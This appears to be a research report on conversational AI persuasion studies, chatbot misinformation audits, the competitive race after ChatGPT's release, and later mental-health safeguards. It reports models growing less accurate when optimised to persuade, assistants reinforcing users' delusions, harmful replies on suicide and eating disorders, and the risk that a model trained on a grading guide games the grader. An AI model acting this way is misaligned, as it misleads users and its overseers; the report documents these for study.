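*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100, talked to one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them, and then rated the statements again. The conversations covered 707 issues and lasted nine minutes on average.

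A typical conversation moved people 9.4 points towards the model's position, compared with a control group. A conversation with GPT-4o had a 41% larger effect than a 200-word message written by the same model. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

Tailoring arguments with personal information about the user made them less than half a point more persuasive on average, although public concern had centred on this kind of tailoring. How developers trained and instructed the models mattered more. Telling a model to use facts and evidence worked best out of eight strategies, moving people 10.6 points compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive.

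The team also trained a reward model to predict how far a reply would change someone's mind instead of how much they would like it. At every turn, the system generated at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest score. This raised a small open model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly the same as that of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. So building a persuasive chatbot doesn't require a leading company's best model.

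Greater persuasiveness came with lower accuracy. The researchers used a language model to check 466,769 factual claims, after comparing a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts in its arguments, its accuracy fell from 78% to 62%. That version was also 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version and 12.5 percentage points less accurate. OpenAI had apparently changed only the later stages of training, so an ordinary product update can affect both persuasiveness and accuracy.

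Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods had an effect of 15.9 points. A chatbot using that combination made 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with an average of 5.6 claims, of which 16% were inaccurate. A user would therefore hear between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one.

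But the false claims do not seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told a model to make things up, it said more false things but did not become more persuasive. People responded to the number of claims, and a model that makes many claims in a short time gets more of them wrong. A developer who rewarded a chatbot for being convincing could therefore make it less accurate, even if no one wanted it to lie.

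*Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) describes separate experiments on real elections. More than 2,300 Americans talked to a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The conversations raised support for the candidate the model supported by 2 to 3 points out of 100, and about a third of that increase remained a month later, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), which puts the effect of political advertising on votes at less than one percentage point. Scientific American reported larger effects among about 1,500 Canadians and 2,100 Poles, and the largest among 500 people discussing a Massachusetts vote on psychedelic drugs. In every country, models arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims, even though the researchers had told all the models to stick to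 facts.

Not every study found that conversation helps. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive or tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Its studies were smaller, so they may have missed a modest difference.

All these participants had agreed to discuss politics with a machine. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, they also knew it would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025). Outside an experiment, few people would choose to spend nine minutes arguing about housing policy with a chatbot that opposes their views, and those who did would also hear from other sources. The laboratory effects are probably close to an upper limit for conversations like these. They are weaker evidence of what happens when a user asks a trusted assistant for advice and doesn't expect persuasion.

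### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

The same ability can correct false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against those reasons over three rounds, while a control group talked to it about something unrelated.

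Belief in the chosen theory fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction was still there two months later. Many psychologists had thought such beliefs met deep emotional needs and would resist evidence. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading.

A chatbot can therefore persuade people without becoming less accurate. In this trial, the model argued for the side with better evidence, so it could rely on true claims. It also did so because researchers had given it that task. An assistant that has learned to agree with its users might instead give a believer more reasons to believe, as some did with users' delusions.

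### How current models do

In July 2026 NewsGuard and the American broadcaster NPR tested six chatbots on 15 recent false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. They asked a neutral and a leading question about each story and, unlike most earlier audits, compared the chatbots with search engines. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that the chatbots corrected the false story about three-quarters of the time.

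Chatbots completely failed to challenge foreign propaganda in 12 of 180 answers (7%), while the first page of search engine results offered only false information in 18 of 120 cases (15%) (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). The AI summaries that some search engines place above their results did worse than the ordinary links. So whether AI misleads people more than the alternative depends on the product, and in this test chatbots did not.

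The remaining chatbot answers were muddled. Meta AI, for example, attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers to the French magazine Le Point, which had never published it, and expressed some doubt only in the sixth paragraph. The 7% can't be compared with NewsGuard's 35% from August 2025, because NPR left out requests to write propaganda and counted muddled answers separately. The chatbots corrected about the same share of false stories as in July 2025.

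Other tests from 2026 had mixed results. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact put 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Its *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that many answers were reliable and that none repeated the main falsehoods about sensitive subjects such as voter ID. But some gave outdated rules as current, or described rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. In a separate analysis that August, Full Fact (2026) found chatbots repeating false claims even after it had published corrections.

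*Introducing NewsBench*, from the AI evaluation company Forum AI, found at least one factual error in about 30% of the news answers it tested, mostly in details such as a date, number or attribution. About a third of answers on subjects relevant to the US midterm elections contained an error. These mistakes are small compared with an invented murder, and much easier to overlook.

### What slow damage would look like

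Researchers found that early assistants made ordinary errors at a steady rate and could persuade people, though few people seem to have used them for persuasion at scale. Many had feared in 2023 that a sudden flood of convincing fakes would decide elections. The findings are good evidence that no such catastrophe happened in 2024, but weak evidence about gradual harm, because an election is a very crude way to detect it.

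Suppose 5% of voters have a conversation that moves each of them 2 points towards the same candidate. The average across all voters moves by 0.1 points. An opinion poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, so the change would be too small for such a poll to detect, but it could still decide a very close election. If different conversations push voters in opposite directions, even a large number of them could leave the average unchanged.

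An assistant's errors could mislead people without ever affecting how they vote. A person who gets a wrong death toll or an outdated benefit rule from an assistant may go on believing it. A chatbot's mistakes could also make readers trust a careful newspaper less. In the BBC's research, 42% of adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its reporting contained errors.

Researchers could look for effects on public knowledge by following the same people over several years, testing what they know about current events and recording how they use AI. Heavy users may already differ from other people, so a randomized experiment would be more convincing. Adding a news quiz to Zhao and colleagues' two-week break from AI would show whether people know more or less without an assistant. The experiment would need about 1,600 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a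 difference of 0.1 standard deviations.

A quiz should also ask how sure people are of their answers, since a confident mistake does more harm than a wrong guess. Questions about trust should separate accurate sources from inaccurate ones. Losing trust in both is a problem, but people who become warier only of inaccurate sources are better informed than before.

Companies could help by releasing random samples of real questions about the news, with personal details removed, for independent experts to check. The experts could then measure the error rate users face, instead of the rate on questions chosen by testers. The long-term comparisons will get harder as more people use assistants and search engines put AI answers above their links, because fewer people will get their information without AI.

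## Did ChatGPT push rivals to release faster and with fewer checks?

ChatGPT very probably led Google to release a chatbot sooner and to accept more risk. Its effect on Microsoft is less clear, because Microsoft had been planning a chatbot for months. The pressure to release quickly existed before ChatGPT, which OpenAI itself seems to have rushed out after hearing a rumour about a competitor.

### Who held back before November 2022

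Several companies had chatbots by 2022 but kept them away from most of the public. They had reason to be wary, since Microsoft had withdrawn its Twitter chatbot Tay within a day in 2016 because users had taught it to make racist remarks. Google announced a chatbot called Meena in 2020 but thought it too risky to release, according to The New York Times' *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*. In August 2022, Google let consumers try a limited version of a later model, LaMDA.

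Meta took more risks. It released a chatbot called Blenderbot in August 2022 and left it up after it made racist comments. Its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, later said people had found Blenderbot boring "because it was made safe" (The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* (2023)). On 15 November Meta released Galactica, which wrote scientific papers on request, and withdrew it after three days of complaints about inaccurate and biased output. Before ChatGPT was released, Chirag Shah, who studies search technology at the University of Washington, said big companies would keep doing this because "they feel like they must, otherwise someone else might" (MIT Technology Review's *Why Meta’s latest large language model only survived three days online* (2022)).

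Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in early 2022 but did not release it. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later said the company had feared starting an arms race and that waiting was "very commercially expensive", according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026).

OpenAI had considered launching a chat assistant in March 2023, alongside GPT-4. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports that in mid-November 2022 Altman heard rumours of Anthropic's chatbot and told his staff to get one ready as quickly as possible. They released ChatGPT about two weeks later, building on projects already under way. This account relies on unnamed sources and appeared while the two companies were competing to sell shares to the public, so their feud may have biased it. If it is right, Anthropic's restraint didn't prevent a race, because rumours of Claude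 were enough to make OpenAI hurry.

### "Low-key research preview"

People at OpenAI called the launch a "low-key research preview". Many employees, including some who worked on safety, did not realise it had happened, according to an account in The Atlantic that Willison quotes. Some who knew bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but ChatGPT passed a million users in five days. Helen Toner, who was on OpenAI's board at the time, later said that Altman had not told the board in advance (Lazzaro (2024)).

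OpenAI probably didn't think hard about how competitors would respond, because staff who expected 100,000 users at most had little reason to think Google would change its plans. The company published its warning about an unsafe race three months after ChatGPT's release, when the race was already visible.

### Google's code red

By December 2022 Google's leaders had declared a "code red". Bloomberg's *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), based on internal documents and accounts from 18 current and former workers, reports that the leaders decided the public might forgive faults in new products if Google called them experiments. Google scores products' readiness in several categories, and Jen Gennai, who led AI governance, told her reviewers that Google might have to lower some of the required scores. Child safety still needed 100%, but for fairness, which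 means reducing bias, "80, 85 percent, or something" might be enough.

Google also proposed a "green lane" to shorten its reviews of potential harm, and planned to "recalibrate" how much risk it would take. On Twitter, Altman called this disappointing and said OpenAI would accept less risk as its models became more powerful.

Employees who tried Google's chatbot, Bard, before its launch were alarmed. One called it "a pathological liar". Another said its advice on landing a plane would regularly lead to a crash, and a third said its scuba-diving advice could kill someone. In February an employee posted "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch" in an internal group, where nearly 7,000 people saw it.

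In March 2023 two Google reviewers recommended blocking the launch of Bard. The New York Times reported that Gennai removed their recommendation from the review document and played down the risks. She replied that reviewers were not supposed to decide whether an experiment went ahead, and that she had added risks to the document. She told Bloomberg that a group of senior leaders had made the final decision. Google opened Bard to some users on 21 March.

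There is good evidence that ChatGPT led Google to weaken its checks. Google had held back similar chatbots for more than two years, then lowered its standards within weeks of ChatGPT's success. However, the accounts come largely from employees who objected, and Google did limit the first release and add safeguards. Some employees thought Bard was safer than its competitors. A small test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate that June only partly supports them, because Bard gave fewer harmful replies than ChatGPT to jailbroken questions about eating disorders but more to plain ones.

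Google's checks had also been fairly weak before ChatGPT. Most ethics reviews were voluntary, and the company had pushed out the two leaders of its ethical AI team, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, by early 2021. Gebru told The Philadelphia Inquirer that people who warned of harm had never had much power: "If we were lucky, we'd get invited to a meeting."

### Microsoft and Meta

Microsoft was worried about falling behind before ChatGPT came out. In 2019 its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wrote in an email that he was "very, very worried" about competitors' progress in AI (Confino (2024)), and Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI that year. By about May 2022, employees were writing internal documents about the dangers of a planned chatbot. That summer the chief executive, Satya Nadella, saw OpenAI's newest model and pushed every product team to adopt AI. In October Microsoft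 moved most members of one of its largest ethics teams to other groups.

All of this happened before ChatGPT's release, so Microsoft would probably have launched a chatbot in Bing anyway. ChatGPT may still have affected the timing and the mood. Microsoft launched the chatbot in February 2023, and some users soon found it could turn hostile. In March the company laid off the rest of the ethics team, although it said hundreds of other employees still worked on such questions.

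The same month, the Microsoft executive Sam Schillace wrote in an internal email that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry now about things the company could fix later, because the first company to launch a product wins in the long run. OpenAI's policy of iterative deployment also relied on fixing faults after release, but OpenAI presented early release as a way to make AI safer, while Schillace was arguing about market share.

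At Meta, employees circulated memos asking for faster approval of AI products, but the memos don't show that Meta dropped any particular check.

Release also gave OpenAI a technical advantage: feedback from users. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that OpenAI's technology was not necessarily better than Google's or Meta's, but the company had spent two years collecting this feedback. Noam Shazeer, a founder of Character.AI, said that engagement rose by more than 30% the first time he applied users' feedback. OpenAI presented learning from users as a benefit to safety, but it also gave competitors a reason to release their own products, since they could not get the same data from a chatbot in a laboratory.

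### *Decoding Intentions* and the value of waiting

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a policy brief that Toner co-wrote for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considered how a company can prove that it means what it says about safety. A "costly signal" is more convincing than a bare promise because the sender gives something up to send it, or will lose something if it breaks its word.

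The brief used Claude as an example. Anthropic waited to release it until another company had released a similarly capable product, and so gave up revenue that it could not expect to recover. The brief treated this sacrifice as credible evidence that Anthropic wanted to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release "appeared to spur". Toner later said that the brief brought the conflict between Altman and the board to a head (Fortune (2024)). The board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and reinstated him within days.

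The word "appeared" fairly reflects what was known. The brief is also better evidence of Anthropic's sincerity than of its decision's effect. A costly signal slows a race only if competitors notice it and wait too. Few people outside Anthropic knew about Claude in 2022, and OpenAI responded by speeding up.

### One week to test GPT-4o

By 2024 OpenAI was under similar pressure. In July 2023 it had promised the White House that it would test new models rigorously. In spring 2024, some members of its safety team felt pressured to rush a new test for catastrophic harm so that GPT-4o could launch in May, according to a Washington Post report reprinted by the Sun Journal. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the testing began. "We basically failed at the process," said one person quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*.

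An OpenAI spokesperson admitted that GPT-4o's launch had been stressful for the safety team but denied that the company had cut corners (Windows Central's *OpenAI reportedly sent RSVPs for GPT-4o's launch party even before testing began*). The news site techyes reported that an unnamed representative acknowledged the review had taken only a week and said the company was rethinking its approach.

Both statements can be true if OpenAI ran every planned test but took less time than its staff wanted. For comparison, GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and OpenAI spent the months until its release in March 2023 evaluating it and adding safeguards. The week in 2024 isn't directly equivalent, because it covered one set of tests and GPT-4o may have needed less work.

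GPT-4o was the model in the later lawsuits over deaths and delusions, but the hurried test was designed to detect other dangers, such as help with biological weapons. Another month of the same testing would probably not have revealed that the model could reinforce a user's delusions, although a less hurried company might have thought to check. OpenAI also chose the launch date itself, and competition is only one possible reason for that choice.

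### The dispute over $10 billion

In January and February 2023, Christiano and Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, debated how much ChatGPT had sped up AI development as a whole. The debate took place in the comments on Christiano's defence of RLHF research. Habryka guessed that ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in making AI more capable, mainly because it had started a race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano thought that estimate was far too high.

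Part of the disagreement was about what counted as investment. Habryka put the 2023 total at $200 billion to $500 billion, including spending inside large technology companies. He guessed that investment varied by about half from year to year, and that half of this variation depended on which products took off. By these estimates, $50 billion to $125 billion depended on which products took off, and $10 billion is 8% to 20% of that.

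Christiano replied that $10 billion was only 2% to 5% of such a large total, and that he could probably agree with that. Another commenter thought Habryka's total was inflated and suggested about $50 billion for the major companies. Adding Habryka's $100 billion for start-ups would bring the total to $150 billion and ChatGPT's share to nearly 7%. Habryka also raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by 50% when he learned that it had reached about 100 million monthly users.

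They still disagreed about how much sooner the release would bring AGI. Christiano said one to four weeks and Habryka eight to sixteen. Three assumptions separate them:

- What the money buys. Habryka thought that money drawn in by ChatGPT would go more directly into building AGI than most AI investment, and would speed it up three to five times as much per dollar.
- Whether the release could start something much bigger. Habryka gave some weight to an unlikely outcome in which ChatGPT made the race far worse. Christiano tends to think that underlying technical progress matters more than any one event.
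- Whether something else would have had the same effect. Christiano thought the public was bound to discover what language models could do, probably when GPT-4 came out.

A simple calculation suggests that the first assumption explains most of the gap. Suppose investment doubles every year and progress depends only on investment. Raising investment by 2% to 5% at every date would then bring progress forward by about 1.5 to 3.7 weeks, close to Christiano's answer. If each extra dollar has three to five times as much effect, the increase is equivalent to 6% to 25%, and progress comes about 4 to 17 weeks sooner, which includes Habryka's whole range. The calculation assumes that the extra investment continues. Christiano thought that if it lasted only one year, the effect would be less than a week.

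Habryka's original $10 billion is small compared with later investment in AI. Microsoft made a new $10 billion investment in OpenAI in early 2023, and Stanford HAI's *AI Spring* lists further deals from the following months, including $350 million for the start-up Adept and $300 million from Google for Anthropic. In November 2026 Anthropic raised $81 billion by selling shares to the public, the largest such sale on record (Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). If ChatGPT were responsible for an eighth of that sale, that would account for Habryka's figure.

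But no total can show how much of the money would have arrived anyway. Microsoft had been investing in OpenAI since 2019 and had seen OpenAI's newest model before ChatGPT came out. Christiano suggested a better measure, which is how much money the release brought forward and by how long.

### A race that began about fifteen weeks early

OpenAI had planned to launch an assistant in March 2023. If it had kept to that plan, Google would probably have had its code red that spring, since ChatGPT came out about 15 weeks before GPT-4. This fits Christiano's guess that GPT-4 would have revealed the technology's abilities anyway, though neither he nor Habryka mentioned the plan.

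Another company might have launched a popular chatbot first. Blake Lemoine, a former Google engineer, said the company had planned to release LaMDA fully by the end of 2022. LeCun said other companies had already matched ChatGPT (Axios' *In AI arms race, ethics may be the first casualty*). A similar contest had already taken place over image generators. OpenAI built safeguards into DALL-E 2, but a smaller competitor then attracted much of the attention with Stable Diffusion, which had far fewer limits.

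ChatGPT probably brought the race forward by a few months rather than causing it. This makes Habryka's estimate harder to defend, because a launch 15 weeks early could bring AGI forward by 8 to 16 weeks only if at least half of that head start lasted until AGI. Christiano's estimate requires between a fifteenth and about a quarter of it to last, which seems more plausible because companies also have to wait for chips, data centres and research results, which a popular product can speed up only so much.

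This reasoning is weaker if ChatGPT's success was partly luck. Google and Microsoft might have responded more calmly to an assistant launched with more preparation, or to one sold only to businesses. Starting a race earlier can also do harm, even if the race would have happened anyway. With another 15 weeks, Google could have fixed some of the faults its reviewers found in Bard, although it might not have used the time that way.

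### Would waiting have made the shock worse?

Defenders of the release can argue that a delay would have led to bigger problems later. If the public had first met this technology as GPT-4, their expectations of AI would have jumped further, and competitors might have panicked more and would have been racing with stronger models. Christiano had made this point about holding back RLHF research, and it matches OpenAI's hope that releasing models gradually would give society time to adapt.

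There is some evidence for this. Within about four months of ChatGPT's release, more than 1,000 researchers and industry figures had called for a six-month pause in developing powerful AI, Italy had temporarily banned ChatGPT, and President Biden had publicly raised the question of whether AI is safe. Without ChatGPT, lawmakers would have started work on AI later. Habryka worried that the race would make regulation harder because Google and Microsoft would have more to lose, but another commenter pointed out that large companies sometimes welcome rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow.

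The argument is less persuasive for a delay of 15 weeks than for one of several years. GPT-4 had already finished training, so it was not going to become much more capable between November and March. Releasing ChatGPT first split one surprise into two, but the first was still large enough that Google treated it as an emergency. OpenAI controlled only the size of each step, and a gradual transition also depends on how competitors react.

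### A harm that isn't in any reply

Christiano's formal definition of low stakes adds up the damage done by an AI system's own replies, as do counts of dangerous advice, deaths and false information. Neither includes how a launch affects other companies.

Google's leaders would have had reason to hurry even if ChatGPT had never given a harmful answer, because they would still have seen a popular product, perhaps an even more popular one, threatening their search business. If Bard then gave someone fatal advice on scuba diving, an investigator would count the death against Bard. In an invented example, a competitor responds to a company's release by launching its own chatbot four months early, and that chatbot contributes to 20 severe harms a month until it is fixed on the original schedule. The early launch has led to 80 severe harms, none of which appears in the first company's records.

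The formal argument relies on developers correcting a fault, by retraining, before it does too much damage. But retraining ChatGPT would not have restored Google's old standards, and neither would withdrawing it in January 2023, because Google by then knew how many people wanted a chatbot. In that sense the launch was a single decision that OpenAI could not undo, which a low-stakes setting is supposed to exclude.

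A company deciding whether a release is low-stakes needs to consider how others are likely to react, which more thorough testing of the model will not reveal. OpenAI is still not responsible for everything its competitors did. Google's leaders, for example, chose to overrule their own reviewers.

### Can one company slow the race down?

In November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. Amodei suggested that the law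 should require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) and *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) each estimate how much difference this would make.

| Measure | What it would delay | Forecast delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
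| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

The delay to pretraining has little effect because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. The waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to every new model and the lost time accumulates, but researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both sets of forecasts use a forecasting model built by Lifland's organisation, the AI Futures Project, so they are not independent. Lifland thinks this forecasting model slightly underestimates the effect of the pretraining delay.

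The forecasts cover a period when AI does much of the research, so they don't apply directly to 2022. But they suggest that a change in one company's schedule can have almost no effect on when the industry reaches its most important milestones. That supports Christiano's lower estimate of ChatGPT's effect.

However, a company that holds back puts less pressure on rivals to follow than one that releases early. Google risked losing customers if it didn't follow OpenAI's release of ChatGPT, whereas a competitor that carries on while Anthropic waits loses nothing and may gain customers. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) in September that earlier temporary slowdowns were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". Anthropic had said in June that a pause would hold only if the leading companies joined it and could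 prove that they had slowed down, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. OpenAI had no such agreement to rely on in 2022, and neither did Anthropic when it held back Claude.

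## What safeguards followed, and how quickly?

Microsoft and OpenAI corrected their most obvious failures within days. They and their competitors took much longer to act on warnings about delusions and children, and OpenAI added ChatGPT's main protections for teenagers only after a family had sued. Most of the safeguards that matter to vulnerable users date from August 2025 or later, nearly three years after ChatGPT's release, and outsiders have tested few of them.

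### Refusals, crisis lines and breaks

ChatGPT's oldest safeguard against suicide is part of its training. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) says that since early 2023 the company has trained its models to refuse instructions for self-harm and to respond with sympathy. If someone expresses suicidal intent, ChatGPT directs them to professional help, such as the 988 crisis line in the US. Separate programs called classifiers check its replies and block those that break the rules. The blocking is stricter for children and for people who have not logged in.

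Both the classifiers and the model's training can fail. OpenAI said some harmful content had got through because a classifier underestimated how serious it was. Training could also become less effective over a long conversation, so that ChatGPT could recommend a crisis line at the first mention of suicide but give a dangerous answer many messages later.

In February 2023 Microsoft limited Bing conversations to five exchanges. From August 2025 ChatGPT only suggested a break during long sessions, and users could ignore the suggestion. When OpenAI announced these reminders, it admitted that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency.

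In September 2025, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* announced that ChatGPT would soon switch to a reasoning model when it detected acute distress, whichever model the user had picked. Reasoning models spend longer on each answer, and in OpenAI's tests they followed safety rules more consistently. The switching was in use by late October, but it helps only people whose distress the system detects.

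In May 2026, OpenAI also addressed warning signs spread across separate conversations. According to OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), a model now writes short factual notes when a user seems to be at serious risk. ChatGPT can consult these notes for a limited time if a later conversation raises the same concern.

### Parental controls and age prediction

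OpenAI launched parental controls on 29 September 2025. Once a parent and a teenager link their accounts, the teenager's account gets stricter limits on violent, sexual and romantic role-play and on extreme beauty ideals. According to OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025), the parent can also block ChatGPT at certain hours or switch off its memory and voice. When the system detects possible self-harm, a small trained team reviews the case and alerts the parent if the teenager seems to be in acute distress.

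The controls depend on the teenager's cooperation. Teenagers have to agree to link their accounts and can unlink them later, although the parent is told. A family that doesn't know a child is talking to ChatGPT about suicide has little reason to set up the controls.

OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) introduced a system on 20 January that removes some of that dependence. A model estimates whether a user is under 18 from the account's age, the hours when the user is active, how they use ChatGPT and the age they gave. The teenage settings apply if the estimate is under 18 or inconclusive. The announcement gave no error rate.

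OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) brought these protections together that August and added alerts to parents about eating disorders. It also described a rule that ChatGPT should not use romantic language with teenagers or encourage them to depend on it emotionally. The Center for Countering Digital Hate had published ChatGPT's harmful replies about eating disorders three years earlier.

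Character.AI introduced a message directing users to a suicide prevention line in October 2024, when Megan Garcia sued over her son's death. A year later, on 29 October 2025, it went further and announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November and limit them to two hours a day until then. Teenagers could still make stories and videos with its characters. The company said it was responding to news reports and questions from regulators.

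### How OpenAI measured its improvement

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that unsuitable replies fell by 65–80% after an update released on 3 October 2025. More than 170 clinicians had contributed by writing ideal answers, grading replies and giving advice. OpenAI used the same written guides to good and bad behaviour to train and evaluate the model.

OpenAI checked the update in three ways. It estimated how often replies in real conversations fell short of the guides. It asked psychiatrists and psychologists to grade more than 1,800 replies to difficult messages, comparing the new model with GPT-4o. It also ran automated tests on more than 1,000 difficult conversations for each type of problem.

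| Type of conversation | Fall in unsuitable replies, real use | Fall in unsuitable replies, graded by clinicians | Automated test: replies that passed, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar problems | 65% | 39% | 27% to 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77% to 91% |
| Emotional reliance | 80% | 42% | 50% to 97% |

The clinicians found less improvement than the automated tests did. In the automated tests, the pass rate for suicide and self-harm rose from 77% to 91%, which means failures fell by 61%. The same calculation gives 89% for psychosis and 94% for emotional reliance. The clinicians should have found more improvement, because they compared the new model with GPT-4o, which OpenAI considered worse in mental health emergencies than the first GPT-5, the baseline for the automated tests. They may have graded different conversations. But a model trained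 on a written guide may also get better at satisfying a grader that uses the same guide than at helping a person.

Clinicians agreed with each other on whether a reply was acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if each had tossed a coin. Whether a reply is acceptable is therefore partly a matter of opinion.

OpenAI's figures for long conversations are hard to reconcile. In October 2025 it said its latest models were more than 95% reliable in difficult long conversations. In May 2026 it said safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm had improved by 50%. A score of 95% can't rise by half, so the second test was probably much harder. If so, the 95% figure overstated how reliable the models were in the conversations that matter most.

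None of these numbers measures what happened to users. City AM's *ChatGPT* asked how often such interventions prevent harm, which a count of better replies can't show.

### What outsiders found

Independent tests have been less encouraging, though most came too early to judge the current product. In autumn 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate reported sending 120 prompts on subjects such as suicide and eating disorders to GPT-5 and GPT-4o. GPT-5 gave 63 harmful replies and GPT-4o gave 52. The difference could be chance, but the test gave no evidence that the newer model was safer. OpenAI objected that the researchers had used the API, which bypasses protections such as routing, and had not tested the October update.

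That November, Common Sense Media and researchers at Stanford published a test of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI using teenage personas. The chatbots generally handled explicit messages about suicide well, but did worse in longer conversations where the signs of illness emerged gradually. OpenAI has described the same weakness.

The Family Online Safety Institute, an American non-profit, tested the parental controls the same month with a simulated teenager's account. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* (2026) reports that the institute found problems with age checks, delays before settings took effect, and exposure to risky content. OpenAI still warns in its documentation that changes may not apply immediately and that some affect only new conversations. Tightening the settings during a crisis might therefore not affect the conversation already under way.

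The 2026 test of 15 chatbots on psychiatric emergencies used single messages, so it provides little evidence about long conversations. A better test of the newer safeguards would follow invented users over weeks, scatter warning signs across separate chats, and use the public product instead of the API. It would also need to include many harmless conversations, because otherwise a chatbot could score well by treating everyone as suicidal.

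### Italy and the Federal Trade Commission

Italy's data protection authority acted first. It issued an order against Replika in February 2023, and at the end of March it told OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. It objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting people's data to train its models and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it four weeks later, after adding privacy information, a way for people to object to the use of their data, and a screen asking users to confirm their age.

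The regulator could keep the product offline, so it got changes in a month. But a child could pass the age screen by lying. The regulator had told OpenAI to have a proper age-verification system by 30 September 2023, but OpenAI did not begin age prediction until January 2026. In December 2024 the regulator fined OpenAI €15 million, which the company contested. In 2025 it fined Replika's maker €5 million and found that the app's age checks were still inadequate.

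The US Federal Trade Commission began an inquiry in September 2025. It ordered Alphabet, Character.AI's maker, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test for harm to children, enforce age limits and make money from engagement. The inquiry is a study that can compel companies to hand over information outsiders lack, but it does not require them to change their products. Studies of this kind often take years.

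### State laws

New York's companion law took effect on 5 November 2025. According to Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul announces safeguards for AI companions operating in New York State* (2025), operators must detect signs of suicidal thoughts, refer the user to a crisis service, and remind users every three hours that they are not talking to a human. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, but individuals can't sue under the law, according to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*.

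The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) has been in force since 1 January 2026. It requires operators to publish how they prevent content that encourages suicide. Operators must also provide a break reminder every three hours and take steps against sexual content when they know a user is a minor. Anyone injured can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

A three-hour reminder is a weak safeguard, because somebody who talks to a chatbot for two and a half hours every night would never see one. From July 2027, SB 243 will also require companies to report how many crisis referrals they issue, but that number is little evidence of whether the referrals work. OpenAI says ChatGPT directed Adam Raine to seek help more than 100 times, so his conversations would have added more than 100 to the count.

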